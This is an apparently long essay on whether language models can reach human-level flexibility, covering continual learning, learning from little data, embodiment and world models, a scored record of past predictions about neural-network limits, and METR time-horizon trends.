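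Patel, in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, replied that learning from people and learning from experience complement each other. Developers have used reinforcement learning to train models that solve olympiad problems and write working software, where answers are objectively right or wrong. That training only works if a model sometimes succeeds, and imitating people gets it to that point. DeepMind's AlphaGo started from human games and became better at Go than any human. AlphaZero learned without human games and became better still, so human data may not be the best starting point, but it didn't prevent AlphaGo from succeeding.

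They also disagreed about how much people learn by imitation. Patel argued that nobody could work out how to hunt seals in the Arctic alone, so hunters have to copy their elders. Sutton accepted this but considered imitation a small addition to the trial-and-error learning that people share with squirrels. It seems more important than that for human flexibility in particular. Someone organising her first raffle has probably seen one, and she can ask a friend about the rules.

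Patel thinks in-context learning already resembles human continual learning over short periods. He suggests that a model could learn to trigger its own weight updates when a problem no longer fits in its context window, though he doesn't know how well that would work. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that a whole system can learn continually even if the language model inside it never changes. Patel still accepts that the lack of continual learning is a real gap. He notes in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that laboratories pay to train models in advance on skills such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. A learner as good as a person could pick these up at work. This is only modest evidence of a gap, because training a skill once for millions of customers might be cheaper even if every copy could learn it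 alone.

Sutton is right that current models adapt too little to the place where they work, and the experiments above support him. But he and Javed don't think this is permanent. Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". His cure gives each weight its own rate of change, so that most weights barely move when the model learns something new, and it regularly adds new units with random weights so that the network doesn't lose its ability to learn. Asked whether this could work for large language models, Javed said "absolutely", although developers would have to train a new model from scratch. He and Sutton are building a company on these ideas, so their optimism needs testing. If they are right, a model that keeps adapting could still be a language model.

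The difference would look decisive if people kept improving at a job for months while models stopped improving after a few days, even with full histories, good notes and weight updates, and if this held across several generations of models and training methods. The second of the three forecasts proposed earlier, in which the rules change in the third week, would be a first step towards testing this. But if a model with only a well-kept notes file improved as fast as new recruits, its frozen weights would matter very little to an employer.

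### Learning from little data

By early adolescence, a child has heard roughly 100 million words. A large language model may train on 20 trillion tokens. Tokens are often shorter than words, so this is probably about 150,000 times as many words as the child has heard. Developers use that much text partly because they have it and more of it helps, so the ratio doesn't show how much a model needs.

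The BabyLM competition tests how well language models learn from little data by limiting entrants to 100 million words or fewer. The 2024 winner, GPT-BERT, was trained both to predict the next word and to fill in blanks. It picked the grammatical sentence from a pair more than 80 per cent of the time. On pairs that tested basic knowledge of the world, it was right less than 60 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50. None of the entries that learned from images as well as text beat the organisers' baseline models. So a network can learn a good deal of grammar from about as many words as a child hears, but very little else that a child knows.

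*Language Is Not All You Need* (Tenenbaum, 2026) similarly distinguishes knowing the rules of a language from being able to think with it. Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, argues that children learn from so little because their brains are built to model the world from the start, so they don't have to discover from data that there are objects, causes and other people with goals. Mice have no language and brains about a thousand times smaller than ours, yet they cope with new places and obstacles. In his view, language comes later and makes an already rational mind much more powerful. He thinks the AI industry is working backwards by starting with language and hoping the rest will emerge.

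The Bayesian models he works with show why a head start saves data. Suppose a new receptionist sees the dentist waive the late-cancellation fee three times, always for a patient with small children. She considers two rules equally likely, that the dentist excuses parents of small children and that he excuses people at random. If one patient in five has small children, the chance of seeing three parents in a row under the second rule is

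1/5 × 1/5 × 1/5 = 1/125

The first rule is now 125 times as likely as the second. Three examples are enough because she started with two sensible rules. If she had also taken seriously thousands of rules like "the dentist excuses people whose surnames have an even number of letters", she would have needed many more examples.

Tenenbaum's best evidence comes from simple physics. Peter Battaglia and Jessica Hamrick built a model that takes a picture of stacked blocks, reconstructs the scene in something like a video-game engine, and simulates the next few moments. It accurately predicts how stable people will think a tower is, without any training on that question. The same approach predicts almost as accurately whether people will expect a bump to a table to knock off more red blocks or more yellow ones. In a study published in January 2025, Luca Schulze Buschoff and colleagues gave similar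 problems to language models that could read images. The models could name the colours of the blocks, but their answers matched people's judgments poorly.

In later work, Tenenbaum's group used a language model only to translate a description, such as "a tall stack of red blocks", into code for a simulation. The simulations predicted people's judgments almost as well as in the version with pictures. The group has since built a prototype that writes a small model of each new situation. Given the winners of several canoe races, it estimates each paddler's strength, and it can revise its estimates if the input adds that one paddler had a stomach virus. Its answers were closer to people's than those of a language model reasoning in ordinary words.

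These experiments measure how closely a system agrees with people, including when people are wrong. That is a suitable test for a theory of the mind, but a forecast about flexibility depends more on whether the system can do the task. The language models in the January 2025 study are also now old. Tenenbaum admits that scientists wrote at least part of the code for the most accurate models, so those models don't yet show how a machine, or a child, could acquire such structure alone.

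Tenenbaum may well be right that flexible thinking requires small, explicit models of new situations. But language models can write code, and they have already used Rodionov's harness to build such models of the ARC-AGI-3 games. The structure he wants could come from the harness or from training instead of a different starting architecture.

#### Does pretraining stand in for evolution?

The comparison between a child's 100 million words and a model's 20 trillion tokens leaves out evolution, which shaped the child's brain before birth, whereas a model starts from random weights. On this view, pretraining stands in for both evolution and childhood, and the fair comparison is between an adult and a trained model learning the same new job. By that comparison, models sometimes learn very efficiently, as GPT-6 Astra did in the ARC-AGI-3 games.

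The size of the genome limits the analogy between evolution and pretraining. The human genome has about three billion letters of at most two bits each, so it can hold no more than about 750 megabytes, and most of that has nothing to do with learning. A model with a trillion 16-bit weights takes up two terabytes, well over 2,000 times as much. Evolution therefore can't have given newborns anything like the detailed knowledge that a model gets from pretraining. It must have supplied something much more compact, such as good learning rules and a few useful expectations about the world.

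This supports Tenenbaum's view that a small amount of the right structure can replace a lot of data. But it also gives reason to think that engineers could find such structure, since it takes up less storage than a film. Patel notes that evolution produced an agent that learns from reward and can also imitate, whereas developers started with imitation and added reward afterwards, but nobody knows whether the order matters.

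Reinforcement learning still makes poor use of experience. Patel points out that a model trained only on whether its final answer was right learns about one bit from an attempt that may be tens of thousands of tokens long. A person who burns a cake can learn several things from that one failure, such as that the oven runs hot and that the tin was too small.

The difference in data would be decisive if trained models needed many times more practice than people on tasks unlike anything in their training, and this ratio stayed about the same across generations of models. The best tests would use work that people rarely write down, such as how a particular workshop repairs its machines. The results on ARC-AGI-3 are evidence against such a lasting gap for short games with immediate feedback, but the gains on *Continual Learning Bench* don't rule one out for longer tasks.

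### Having a body

LeCun has a data argument that seems to turn the previous one upside down. In IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), a Chinese news report on one of his interviews, he calculates that a four-year-old has taken in as much data as the largest language models. A child of that age has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and roughly two megabytes a second reach the brain through the optic nerves:

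2,000,000 bytes × 3,600 seconds × 16,000 hours = 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes

On the other side, he puts the training text at 20 to 30 trillion tokens of about three bytes each, or 0.6 to 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes. The arithmetic is right, and 16,000 hours is a reasonable 11 hours a day. He concludes that training only on text will never produce human-level AI. (The report adds that reading all this text would take a person several thousand years. At 250 words a minute for eight hours a day, it would take more than 400,000.)

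If vision counts as data, children don't learn from little data. A sceptic could combine the two arguments by saying that children need so few words because they have already seen so much. That is plausible, but it would mean that the model is the one short of data, and more video might fix that.

However, bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn. The 100 million words that a child hears by early adolescence would take up about 600 megabytes as text. At LeCun's rate, a child sees that much in five minutes, but the words are worth more to the child than five more minutes of looking around. LeCun said in India in February 2026 that all the public text on the internet amounts to about 30 minutes of uploads to YouTube, according to Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*. Those uploads surely don't contain as much useful knowledge as the internet's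 text. Most of what a child sees also barely changes from one second to the next, and much of it is the same few rooms.

LeCun could answer that repetition helps, because seeing a thousand cups fall teaches a child how cups behave. But then his argument depends on what the data contain, not on both figures being near 10¹⁴.

People blind from birth are a more direct test. LeCun counts only data that arrives through the optic nerves, so by his calculation a blind four-year-old has received none. Yet blind people grow up to be lawyers, programmers and parents, and they adapt to new tasks as other people do. Many of them know that orange looks more like red than like blue, which they must have learned from what others say. Vision can't be necessary for human flexibility, so the argument from the quantity of visual data fails. But blind children still touch, hear and move about, and they can learn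 from this that cups fall and doors open, so people may still need some kind of physical contact with the world.

The argument also applies only to models trained solely on text. Most leading language models now handle images, and they still count as language models under the definition proposed earlier. So would a model trained on video and robot movements. LeCun has a separate argument against some of these broader models. He told his audience in India that agents have to predict the consequences of their actions and that language models can't. He also said that generative methods, which predict data piece by piece, work for language because it consists of discrete symbols, but fail for continuous, noisy data such as video.

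#### World models and robots

LeCun's alternative is a world model, a system that predicts how its surroundings will change, including in response to its own actions. He left Meta to build such systems at a new company, AMI, for which he raised a reported $1 billion (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). In June 2025, before he left, Meta researchers released V-JEPA 2, an example of this approach. It learned from more than a million hours of internet video by predicting the hidden parts of each clip. It predicts a summary of each hidden part, encoded as a vector, rather than every pixel, so it doesn't need to guess the exact position of each leaf on a tree.

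The researchers then gave it less than 62 hours of robot recordings so that it could learn what movements do. To control a robot arm, it receives a picture of the desired result and picks the movement a that makes this distance smallest:

distance = difference between predicted summary (current view, a) and summary (goal picture)

The robot picked up unfamiliar objects and put them where they belonged in 65 to 80 per cent of attempts in laboratories it had never seen. This is impressive after so little practice with a robot, and it supports LeCun's view that watching video teaches a system something useful about acting. But moving a cup to a place shown in a picture is much simpler than making coffee in a stranger's kitchen. The result also doesn't show that language models couldn't do the same.

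Robots built on language models have made progress too. In 2023, Google DeepMind created RT-2 by taking a model that had learned from text and images on the web and training it to produce robot movements as if they were words. RT-2 succeeded in 62 per cent of tests in unfamiliar situations, compared with 32 per cent for its predecessor, which had learned mainly from robot recordings. This improvement suggests that text and images can teach a model something about the physical world. In 2025, the company Physical Intelligence used a model with a similar design, π0.5, to tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that weren't in its training data, though it still made mistakes.

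LeCun also often says that no robot can do what a cat can do. He is probably right, and a forecast that includes physical work should take this seriously. But a cat can't book a dental appointment or plan a school trip, so the comparison doesn't show that these tasks require a cat's agility. It also doesn't separate the language model's limits from those of the rest of the robot. Motors, sensors and batteries, which a better network wouldn't fix, could explain part of the difference.

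His claim that language models can't predict the consequences of actions already looks too strong, given how well the best ones plan their moves in the ARC-AGI-3 games. A weaker version, limited to less predictable places such as kitchens, could still be true.

To find out whether a body matters for desk work, researchers could train two models on the same text and images and give only one of them extensive practice with a robot. They would then test both on new computer-based tasks that require physical common sense, such as planning the order in which to empty a flooded storeroom. If the model with robot practice did much better, and no amount of extra video or simulation let the other catch up, the lack of bodily experience would be a serious obstacle for ordinary language models. Equal performance would suggest that it is not, at least for work done at a computer. Researchers would still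 need to test physical work separately, in kitchens that neither the robot nor its developers had seen.

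## How past predictions of permanent limits turned out

People have predicted permanent limits for neural networks since the 1960s, and some of those predictions are now old enough to check. Their record can help us judge new ones. To score each prediction, we need to know what the person claimed and why, and if the claim failed, what had changed. A network that passes a test its predecessor failed might have a new architecture, different training, more weights or better software around it, and only some of these changes count against a claim about architecture.

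### Perceptrons: a theorem and a guess

The best-known prediction concerns the perceptron, a simple neural network that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced in 1958. A perceptron has many small detectors that each look at part of a picture and report 1 or 0. It multiplies each report f by a weight a, adds up the results, and answers "yes" if the total is above a threshold t:

a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₙfₙ > t

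In a perceptron, learning changes the weights and the threshold, but not the detectors. Minsky and Papert proved in *Perceptrons* (1969) that if each detector takes input from only a small region, no perceptron can always determine whether a figure is in one piece.

One version of the proof uses three long parallel lines. At each end, a short stroke joins the middle line to either the top line or the bottom line. All three lines are connected if the strokes go to different lines, but one is left separate if both strokes go to the same line. Suppose that with both strokes at the top, the perceptron's total is 1 below the threshold, so it correctly outputs "no". Moving either stroke to the bottom connects the figure, so each move must raise the total, say by 2, to put it above the threshold.

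| Left stroke | Right stroke | All connected? | Total minus threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | Top | No | −1 |
| Bottom | Top | Yes | +1 |
| Top | Bottom | Yes | +1 |
| Bottom | Bottom | No | +3 |

No detector covers both ends, so moving both strokes must raise the total by 4. The perceptron then outputs "yes" for a disconnected figure. Other numbers lead to the same mistake, so training can't prevent it. Minsky and Papert also considered detectors that take input from scattered points. On a grid of 100 by 100 points, some detectors would each need input from many hundreds of them.

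These theorems still hold, but they cover only networks with a single layer of adjustable weights. A second layer would solve the problem for these four figures, with a unit that responds only when both strokes are at the bottom and subtracts 4 from the total. Minsky and Papert had only a guess about deeper networks in general. O'Toole (2026), in *Quote Origin*, traces their phrase "our intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile" to 1969 and calls it the greatest misjudgment in the history of modern technology. That is a little unfair, since they presented the judgment as an intuition and said that confirming or rejecting it was an important research problem.

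They had some grounds for pessimism. Nobody had a good way to train networks with several layers, and they reported that perceptrons usually did well on very simple problems but got worse quickly as the problems got harder, even with larger machines or longer runs. In 1986, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, which works out how much each weight in every layer contributed to an error. *One AI or Many?* (Papert, 1988) describes a small network that learned by backpropagation to answer "yes" when exactly one of its two inputs was on, which a single layer can't do. It needed 2,232 presentations of the four possible input combinations, and Papert wondered whether to be more impressed that it had learned at all or that it had learned so slowly.

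When Minsky and Papert reissued *Perceptrons* in 1988, they again predicted that multilayer networks would fail to scale up. They were wrong, as developers have since trained networks with billions of weights by the same basic method used then. The architecture, training and scale of neural networks have all changed since the book first appeared.

People still argue about whether this could have happened sooner. In a discussion of *The Perceptron Controversy*, an essay about the book, the essay's author estimates that $10,000 of hardware from 1970 could have trained TD-Gammon, a successful backgammon network of the 1990s, within a day. The estimate assumes that a dollar bought a million calculations a second, which is far too many. The fastest computer of 1970 cost millions of dollars and performed perhaps ten million a second, so TD-Gammon's 20 trillion calculations would have taken it about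 three weeks. Somebody could have paid for one run, but probably not for the failed attempts that usually come before a success.

Minsky later complained of a "false rumor" that a different training method had removed the limits he and Papert had found. He said that because people believed it, nobody had made progress in understanding the limits of networks with many layers but no loops. A single pass through a transformer is such a network, and proofs about single passes have since supplied some of the understanding he wanted. But many layers did overcome the limits in the 1969 theorems, at least for pictures of a fixed size. Papert was more cautious, because he and Minsky had sometimes taken years to prove an intuition about perceptrons or find out that it was wrong, even though they knew perceptrons extremely well. The experience gave him a deep respect for how hard it is to be sure what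 a computational system can't do.

### Systematic thought

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks don't explain a feature of human thought they called systematicity. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. One would expect this if thoughts consist of symbols that a mind can rearrange. But a neural network, they argued, could just as easily have one thought without the other.

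*LLMs and Human Cognition*, a blog post about these debates, says Fodor and Pylyshyn claimed that networks can't in principle learn language. Their original argument was less absolute, since they allowed that a network might be systematic if it worked as a symbol system underneath, just as an ordinary computer runs on transistors. This exception makes their claim hard to score, because they could explain any systematic network by saying that a symbol system had formed inside it.

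Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested the idea in *Generalization without Systematicity* (2018). They trained recurrent networks to translate commands such as "walk twice" into sequences of actions. The networks did almost perfectly on new commands similar to those in their training. But when the training showed "jump" only on its own and the other verbs in many combinations, the networks got only about 1 per cent of commands such as "jump twice" right. People can usually combine a new verb with words they already know as soon as they learn it.

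In 2023, Lake and Baroni published a network that passed. They trained a standard transformer on a long series of small language-learning problems, each with different meanings for its words, so memorising any one vocabulary didn't help. It learned to combine new words about as well as people in the same experiment, who were right about 80 per cent of the time, and it made some of the same kinds of mistake. Its architecture differed from that of the 2018 networks, but the training seems to have mattered more, because the same transformer did much worse with ordinary training.

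The success was also narrower than the word "systematic" suggests. The new network still failed when a command needed a longer sequence of actions than any in its training. A supporter of Fodor and Pylyshyn could add that people don't need thousands of specially designed exercises to understand "jump twice". So the prediction one might have drawn from the 2018 failures was wrong, but the original argument about explanation remains unresolved.

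The linguist Noam Chomsky, whose views were close to Fodor and Pylyshyn's, has since made the objection mentioned earlier, that language models learn unnatural languages too easily. He said in an interview that they learn these exactly as well as real ones. *LLMs and Human Cognition* defends him against the charge that he simply reversed the old argument that networks learn too little, because both versions assume that people are born with skills that shape how they learn to speak. This defence may be fair, but if learning too little and learning too much both count against networks, no amount of success at language will settle the matter.

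The newer objection, that language models learn unnatural languages "exactly as well" as natural ones, was at least testable. In *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024), Julie Kallini and colleagues trained small models on English and on versions of it with unnatural rules, such as shuffled word orders. The models learned ordinary English more efficiently, so the claim was too strong.

### Meaning, an octopus and a phone

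In *Making AI meaningful again*, Landgrebe and Smith (2019) warned of serious problems with deep neural networks, especially for language. They thought a trained network doesn't generalise, so it would soon become invalid if the relation between its inputs and the right outputs changed even slightly. They also believed a transformer compresses each sentence into a single list of 1,024 numbers and loses the relations between its words.

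Anders Søgaard, a computer scientist, replied to Landgrebe and Smith in the philosophy journal *Synthese* in 2022. He argued that they had misunderstood the design of transformers, which keep a separate vector for every token and use attention to relate them. He also thought they were wrong about generalisation, since transformers coped with unfamiliar data better than most other systems. Later evidence supports him, because a model that can work out the rules of an unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 game has coped with more than a minor change.

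Landgrebe and Smith (2023), in *Why machines do not understand*, made a weaker claim about performance. They accepted that a model's answers can be very convincing when a question resembles its training data, but said the model invents things when the data contained little or nothing similar. This claim has held up better, since models still make up facts, often about obscure topics.

Landgrebe and Smith argued mainly that a written sentence keeps only traces of what its writer meant, in the way the symbols fit together. In their view, training captures those patterns, and a human reader has to put the meaning back. They concluded that machines will never understand anything, partly because they think it is impossible to model a will or consciousness mathematically.

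Søgaard tried to show how a machine might connect words with things. In his example, a radio with a one-pixel camera listens to talk programmes. From the contexts in which people use colour words, it learns a map of how similar the words are, with "violet" closer to "purple" than to "yellow". Its camera provides a second map, of how similar the colours themselves are. If the two maps have nearly the same shape, the radio can line them up and match words to colours without anyone showing it which word goes with which colour. This wouldn't work if every colour were equally far from every other, because the maps would then fit together in many ways.

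Landgrebe and Smith objected that he had given the radio a will, because in his story it wants to learn what colour words mean. But lining up two maps is a calculation, and it gives the same result whether or not the radio wants anything. They would presumably answer that the radio still only matches symbols to numbers. By that standard, no behaviour could ever count as understanding, so their prediction of "never" can't be scored as right or wrong. The prediction also has little bearing on flexibility, since a model could do a new job badly or brilliantly without understanding anything in their sense.

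Søgaard also criticized Landgrebe and Smith's alternative to transformers, a program that uses handwritten rules to translate sentences into logic. He argued that if such a program could understand language, so could a transformer that imitated it, because transformers can in theory compute anything a computer can. That theoretical result depends on generous assumptions about precision and the number of steps. Even so, the argument is a problem for anyone who thinks handwritten rules can give a machine meaning but training can't. Landgrebe and Smith's later position, that no machine understands, avoids this problem because it rules out understanding in both cases.

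Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that text alone can't supply meaning. They imagined two people on separate islands who send messages through an undersea cable. A clever octopus taps the cable and learns the patterns without ever seeing the islands. Then it cuts the cable and starts to answer in place of one of them. It can manage small talk, but when the other person is chased by a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, it can't help, because it doesn't know what the words refer to.

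Bender and Koller illustrated the point with GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019. It gave useless replies to a request for help from someone facing a bear with only sticks, and it couldn't reliably complete "Three plus five equals". Later in 2020, the writer Gwern Branwen tried such prompts on GPT-3 and often got sensible answers. GPT-3 had much the same architecture as GPT-2 but over 100 times as many weights. Its training text ended before Bender and Koller's paper came out, so it can't have learned the answers from the paper.

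Scale was therefore enough to fix these failures, but this doesn't refute the octopus argument. The prompts were only illustrations, and the internet contains far more about bears and sticks than two islanders' messages would. Bender and Koller define meaning as the link between words and what a speaker intends to convey, so a useful answer doesn't prove that a model has grasped meaning. But the argument would have been wrong as a forecast that text-trained models wouldn't give useful advice about unfamiliar emergencies.

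LeCun made a much clearer prediction in a January 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. If you put a phone on a table and push the table, the phone moves too. LeCun believed that no text explains this, because it is too obvious to write down. He therefore said that a model trained on text would never learn it, not even a "GPT-5000". By 2023, language models were correctly answering that the phone would move. They had more training and probably more weights than the models he had in mind, but still used transformers.

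LeCun's mistake was to assume that a model can learn a fact only from text that states it. People write about trays, shelves, moving vans and spilled drinks, and a model can combine what it learns from all of these. LeCun could reply that he meant predicting exactly how a real phone will slide, which is much harder than answering a question about a table. That would preserve his general claim, which he later supported with his calculation about visual data. But he said "never" about an example that anyone could check, and that prediction failed after about a year.

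### Planning before and after reasoning models

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, has long argued that language models can't plan by themselves. He thinks they produce plausible-looking plans that another program should check. His group tests this with Blocksworld problems, in which the solver must rearrange stacks of blocks one at a time. In 2023, GPT-4 solved about a third of them. When the group replaced the names of the actions with unrelated words, so that picking up a block became "attack", GPT-4 solved fewer than 5 per cent, even though the logic was the same.

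This was good evidence that GPT-4 relied heavily on familiar words. In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before answering. Kambhampati's group found that it solved 97.8 per cent of the ordinary problems and 52.8 per cent of the disguised ones. On larger problems that needed at least 20 steps, it solved only about 24 per cent. It also often produced plans for problems that had no solution. An ordinary planning program could solve all the solvable problems, and much more cheaply.

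Augusto Corrêa, André Pereira and Jendrik Seipp tested newer models a year later, in *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*. GPT-5 solved about as many standard planning problems as LAMA, a strong conventional planner. Disguising the names in the problems still lowered every model's performance, but by less than it had for earlier models.

Whether Kambhampati was wrong that "language models can't plan" depends on what he meant by "language models". He described o1 as a large reasoning model, a different kind of system from the language models he had criticised. OpenAI hasn't published o1's full design, but the changes it has described are to the training and the length of the chain of thought. Under the definition proposed earlier, o1 is still a language model, so the claim was true of the models he tested but false as a forecast. If he meant only models that answer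 without long reasoning, the claim has held up much better, and it agrees with the proofs about single passes.

### Limits that have lasted

Some sceptics' predictions held up better. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that programmers would never capture common sense by writing it out as facts and rules. He thought people rely on skills and bodily experience they can't fully put into words. In 1984, Douglas Lenat began Cyc, the most determined attempt to do what Dreyfus had said was impossible. His team spent decades writing down millions of everyday facts, such as that people can't be in two places at once, but never produced a program with general common sense.

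Dreyfus was right about handwritten rules, at least so far. Machines got much better at common sense when engineers stopped writing rules and trained networks instead. Similarly, the perceptron theorems still hold for single-layer networks, but engineers avoided those limits by building deeper ones. A sceptic about transformers could be right in the same way if transformers never become as flexible as people but a successor with a different architecture does. Whether that would count as a failure for language models depends on whether the successor is also a language model.

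The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in *Mind Children* (1988) that computers could match adults on intelligence tests far more easily than they could match a one-year-old at seeing and moving about. He didn't think their difficulty with seeing and moving was permanent. His ranking is still roughly right after almost forty years, since models now do well at olympiad mathematics while robots still make mistakes when tidying a kitchen.

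Catastrophic forgetting has also lasted since 1989, although even the small models O'Neill and colleagues trained are enormous by the standards of the time. This gives reason to doubt that every weakness will disappear with scale, though the case never involved a prediction that the problem would last.

### Dates that optimists missed

In 1965, Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. He and Allen Newell had built programs that proved theorems in logic and solved puzzles, and he assumed that the same methods would extend to everything else. By 1985, machines hadn't come close. In 1958, he and Newell had also expected a computer to be world chess champion within ten years, but no computer beat the reigning champion in a match until 1997.

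In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because it was completely obvious that deep learning would do better than they did within five years, though he added that it might take ten. He based this on how quickly neural networks were improving at recognising images. Both deadlines have passed, and hospitals still employ radiologists and train new ones. Hinton has since said that he meant only reading scans, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction.

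Programs can now match radiologists at some kinds of image reading, but radiologists also compare a scan with a patient's history, decide which examination to do next and talk to other doctors. Hinton had good evidence about image reading but drew a conclusion about the whole profession. Sceptics make a similar mistake when they infer a permanent limit from one failed test.

Driverless cars also took longer than Tesla and Ford predicted, but a prediction that cars would never drive themselves would have been wrong as well. Elon Musk said in October 2016 that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and in 2019 that over a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road the following year. Neither happened. Ford promised in 2016 to have cars without steering wheels carrying passengers by 2021, and it didn't. But in October 2020, Waymo opened a taxi service with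 no driver in the car to the general public in part of the Phoenix area, and it has since expanded to other cities.

These forecasts failed largely because the last part of the work was harder than the first. A car that can drive on an ordinary motorway still has to respond correctly when a police officer waves it through a red light. Forecasts about whether language models will match human flexibility have the same problem.

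### What rate the record supports

The table lists what people predicted, but not how confident they were. Several sceptical entries are tests that accompanied an argument, rather than the argument itself.

| Prediction or test | Result by December 2026 | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Minsky and Papert: perceptrons with local detectors can't recognise connected figures | Holds, because it is a theorem | Engineers moved to deeper networks |
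| Minsky and Papert: deeper networks are sterile | Wrong | Architecture, training and scale |
| Fodor and Pylyshyn: networks don't explain systematic thought | Can't be scored from behaviour | Not applicable |
| Lake and Baroni's "jump" commands | Passed in 2023 | Architecture and training |
| Landgrebe and Smith: minor changes make a trained network invalid | Wrong | Training and scale |
| Landgrebe and Smith: machines will never understand | Can't be scored | Not applicable |
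| Bender and Koller's prompts | Passed in 2020 | Scale |
| LeCun's phone on the table | Wrong by 2023 | Training and probably scale |
| Kambhampati's block problems | Mostly passed in 2024, except the larger and disguised ones | Training and chain of thought |
| Dreyfus: handwritten rules won't capture common sense | Holds so far | Engineers moved to trained networks |
| Moravec: moving and seeing are harder than intelligence tests | Roughly holds so far | Not applicable |
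| Simon: machines will do any human work by 1985 | Wrong | Not applicable |
| Hinton: deep learning will beat radiologists in five to ten years | Wrong about the job, partly right about reading scans | Not applicable |
| Musk: a Tesla will cross the United States by itself by the end of 2017 | Wrong | Not applicable |

These cases are a poor guide to how often sceptics or optimists are wrong, because people chose to remember them, mostly for being embarrassing. Six sceptical claims or tests about trained networks have wholly or mostly fallen, but that doesn't show that such limits always fall, just as the last three rows don't show that optimists are always wrong.

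Suppose 100 researchers each name something that neural networks will never do, and 30 of them are proved wrong within 20 years. The other 70 predictions still stand, but none has been confirmed, because "never" has no end date. Anyone who counts only the settled predictions gets a failure rate of 100 per cent. Memory also distorts the count. If people remember 80 per cent of the predictions that failed and 10 per cent of those that stand, they will recall 24 failures and 7 standing predictions, and estimate a failure rate of 77 per cent instead of 30 per cent.

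Optimists' correct predictions are just as easy to forget. People still discuss Turing's forecast that machines would do well in his conversation test by about 2000. Hardly anyone mentions that in the same sentence he forecast that computers would by then store about a billion binary digits. That is 125 megabytes, about as much memory as a home computer had in 2000.

Passing a test can also be misleading, because the model may have memorised the answers. Millière and Buckner point out that networks can memorise the labels of millions of examples even when the labels are random and there is no rule to learn. They suggest treating memorisation as the default explanation for a model's success until other evidence rules it out. For GPT-3 and the bear, the date of the training text rules out only one source of memorised answers. The disguised block problems are a better check, because a memorised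 solution is much less useful when all the names have changed.

A fairer record would start with lists of predictions, with dates, written before anyone knew which would become famous. The roboticist Rodney Brooks published such a list on 1 January 2018, covering driverless cars, artificial intelligence and space travel, and has scored it every year since. A few hundred lists like his, from optimists and sceptics, could be used to calculate a failure rate, although it would still mix easy predictions with hard ones.

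The cases in the table can still change someone's estimate a little. What matters is how much more likely these results would be if there were no permanent gap than if there were one. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 50 per cent probability of a permanent gap. She thinks there was an 80 per cent chance that the six tests and claims would fall by now if there is no such gap, and a 50 per cent chance if there is, since a model could pass all six and still be bad at learning new jobs. Her new probability is

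(0.5 × 0.5) ÷ (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.38

These numbers are only an illustration, and anyone who thinks models would have passed the tests either way should not change their estimate. The record should count more against claims that a specific task is out of reach when current models fail it. Models passed Bender and Koller's prompts within months, the phone test after about a year and the ordinary block problems after about two. At least two of these three successes involved no known change of architecture. Forecasts about whole jobs, however, have been too optimistic. More than sixty years after Simon's prediction, machines still can't do all human work, and driverless taxis arrived years late and in only a few places. So a forecaster should expect models to pass most of today's named tests sooner than sceptics think, but to take over whole jobs later than optimists think.

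## Turning trends and expert opinion into a probability

Many forecasters start by extending a trend. Suppose a dentist's new receptionist books 10 appointments an hour in her first week, 12 in her second and 14 in her third. At that rate of improvement, she will book 110 an hour in week 51, but if each phone call takes two minutes, she can book at most 30. Extending the trend assumes that whatever made her faster will keep doing so and that nothing will limit her. The trend also doesn't measure how well she handles unusual requests, which may matter more to the dentist than her speed.

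Forecasts about language models can go wrong in both ways. The trends people most often extend are the Epoch Capabilities Index and the time horizons measured by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models.

### How long a task can a model do?

METR rates the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the test has over a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR times people on most of them and estimates the rest. Each model then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve of roughly this form to the results:

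chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, and b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50 per cent, so h is the model's 50 per cent time horizon. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, and models usually finish much sooner than people do.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more.

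The speed of the trend depends on which years one counts. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, and several later estimates are close to four months. The choice of rate greatly affects a forecast, as the table shows by extending each rate for three years from a starting point of 16 hours. It counts 2,000 hours as a working year.

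| Doubling time | Horizon after three years |
|---|---|
| 7 months | 565 hours, or about 14 weeks of full-time work |
| 4 months | 8,192 hours, or about 4 years |
| 89 days | About 81,000 hours, or about 40 years |

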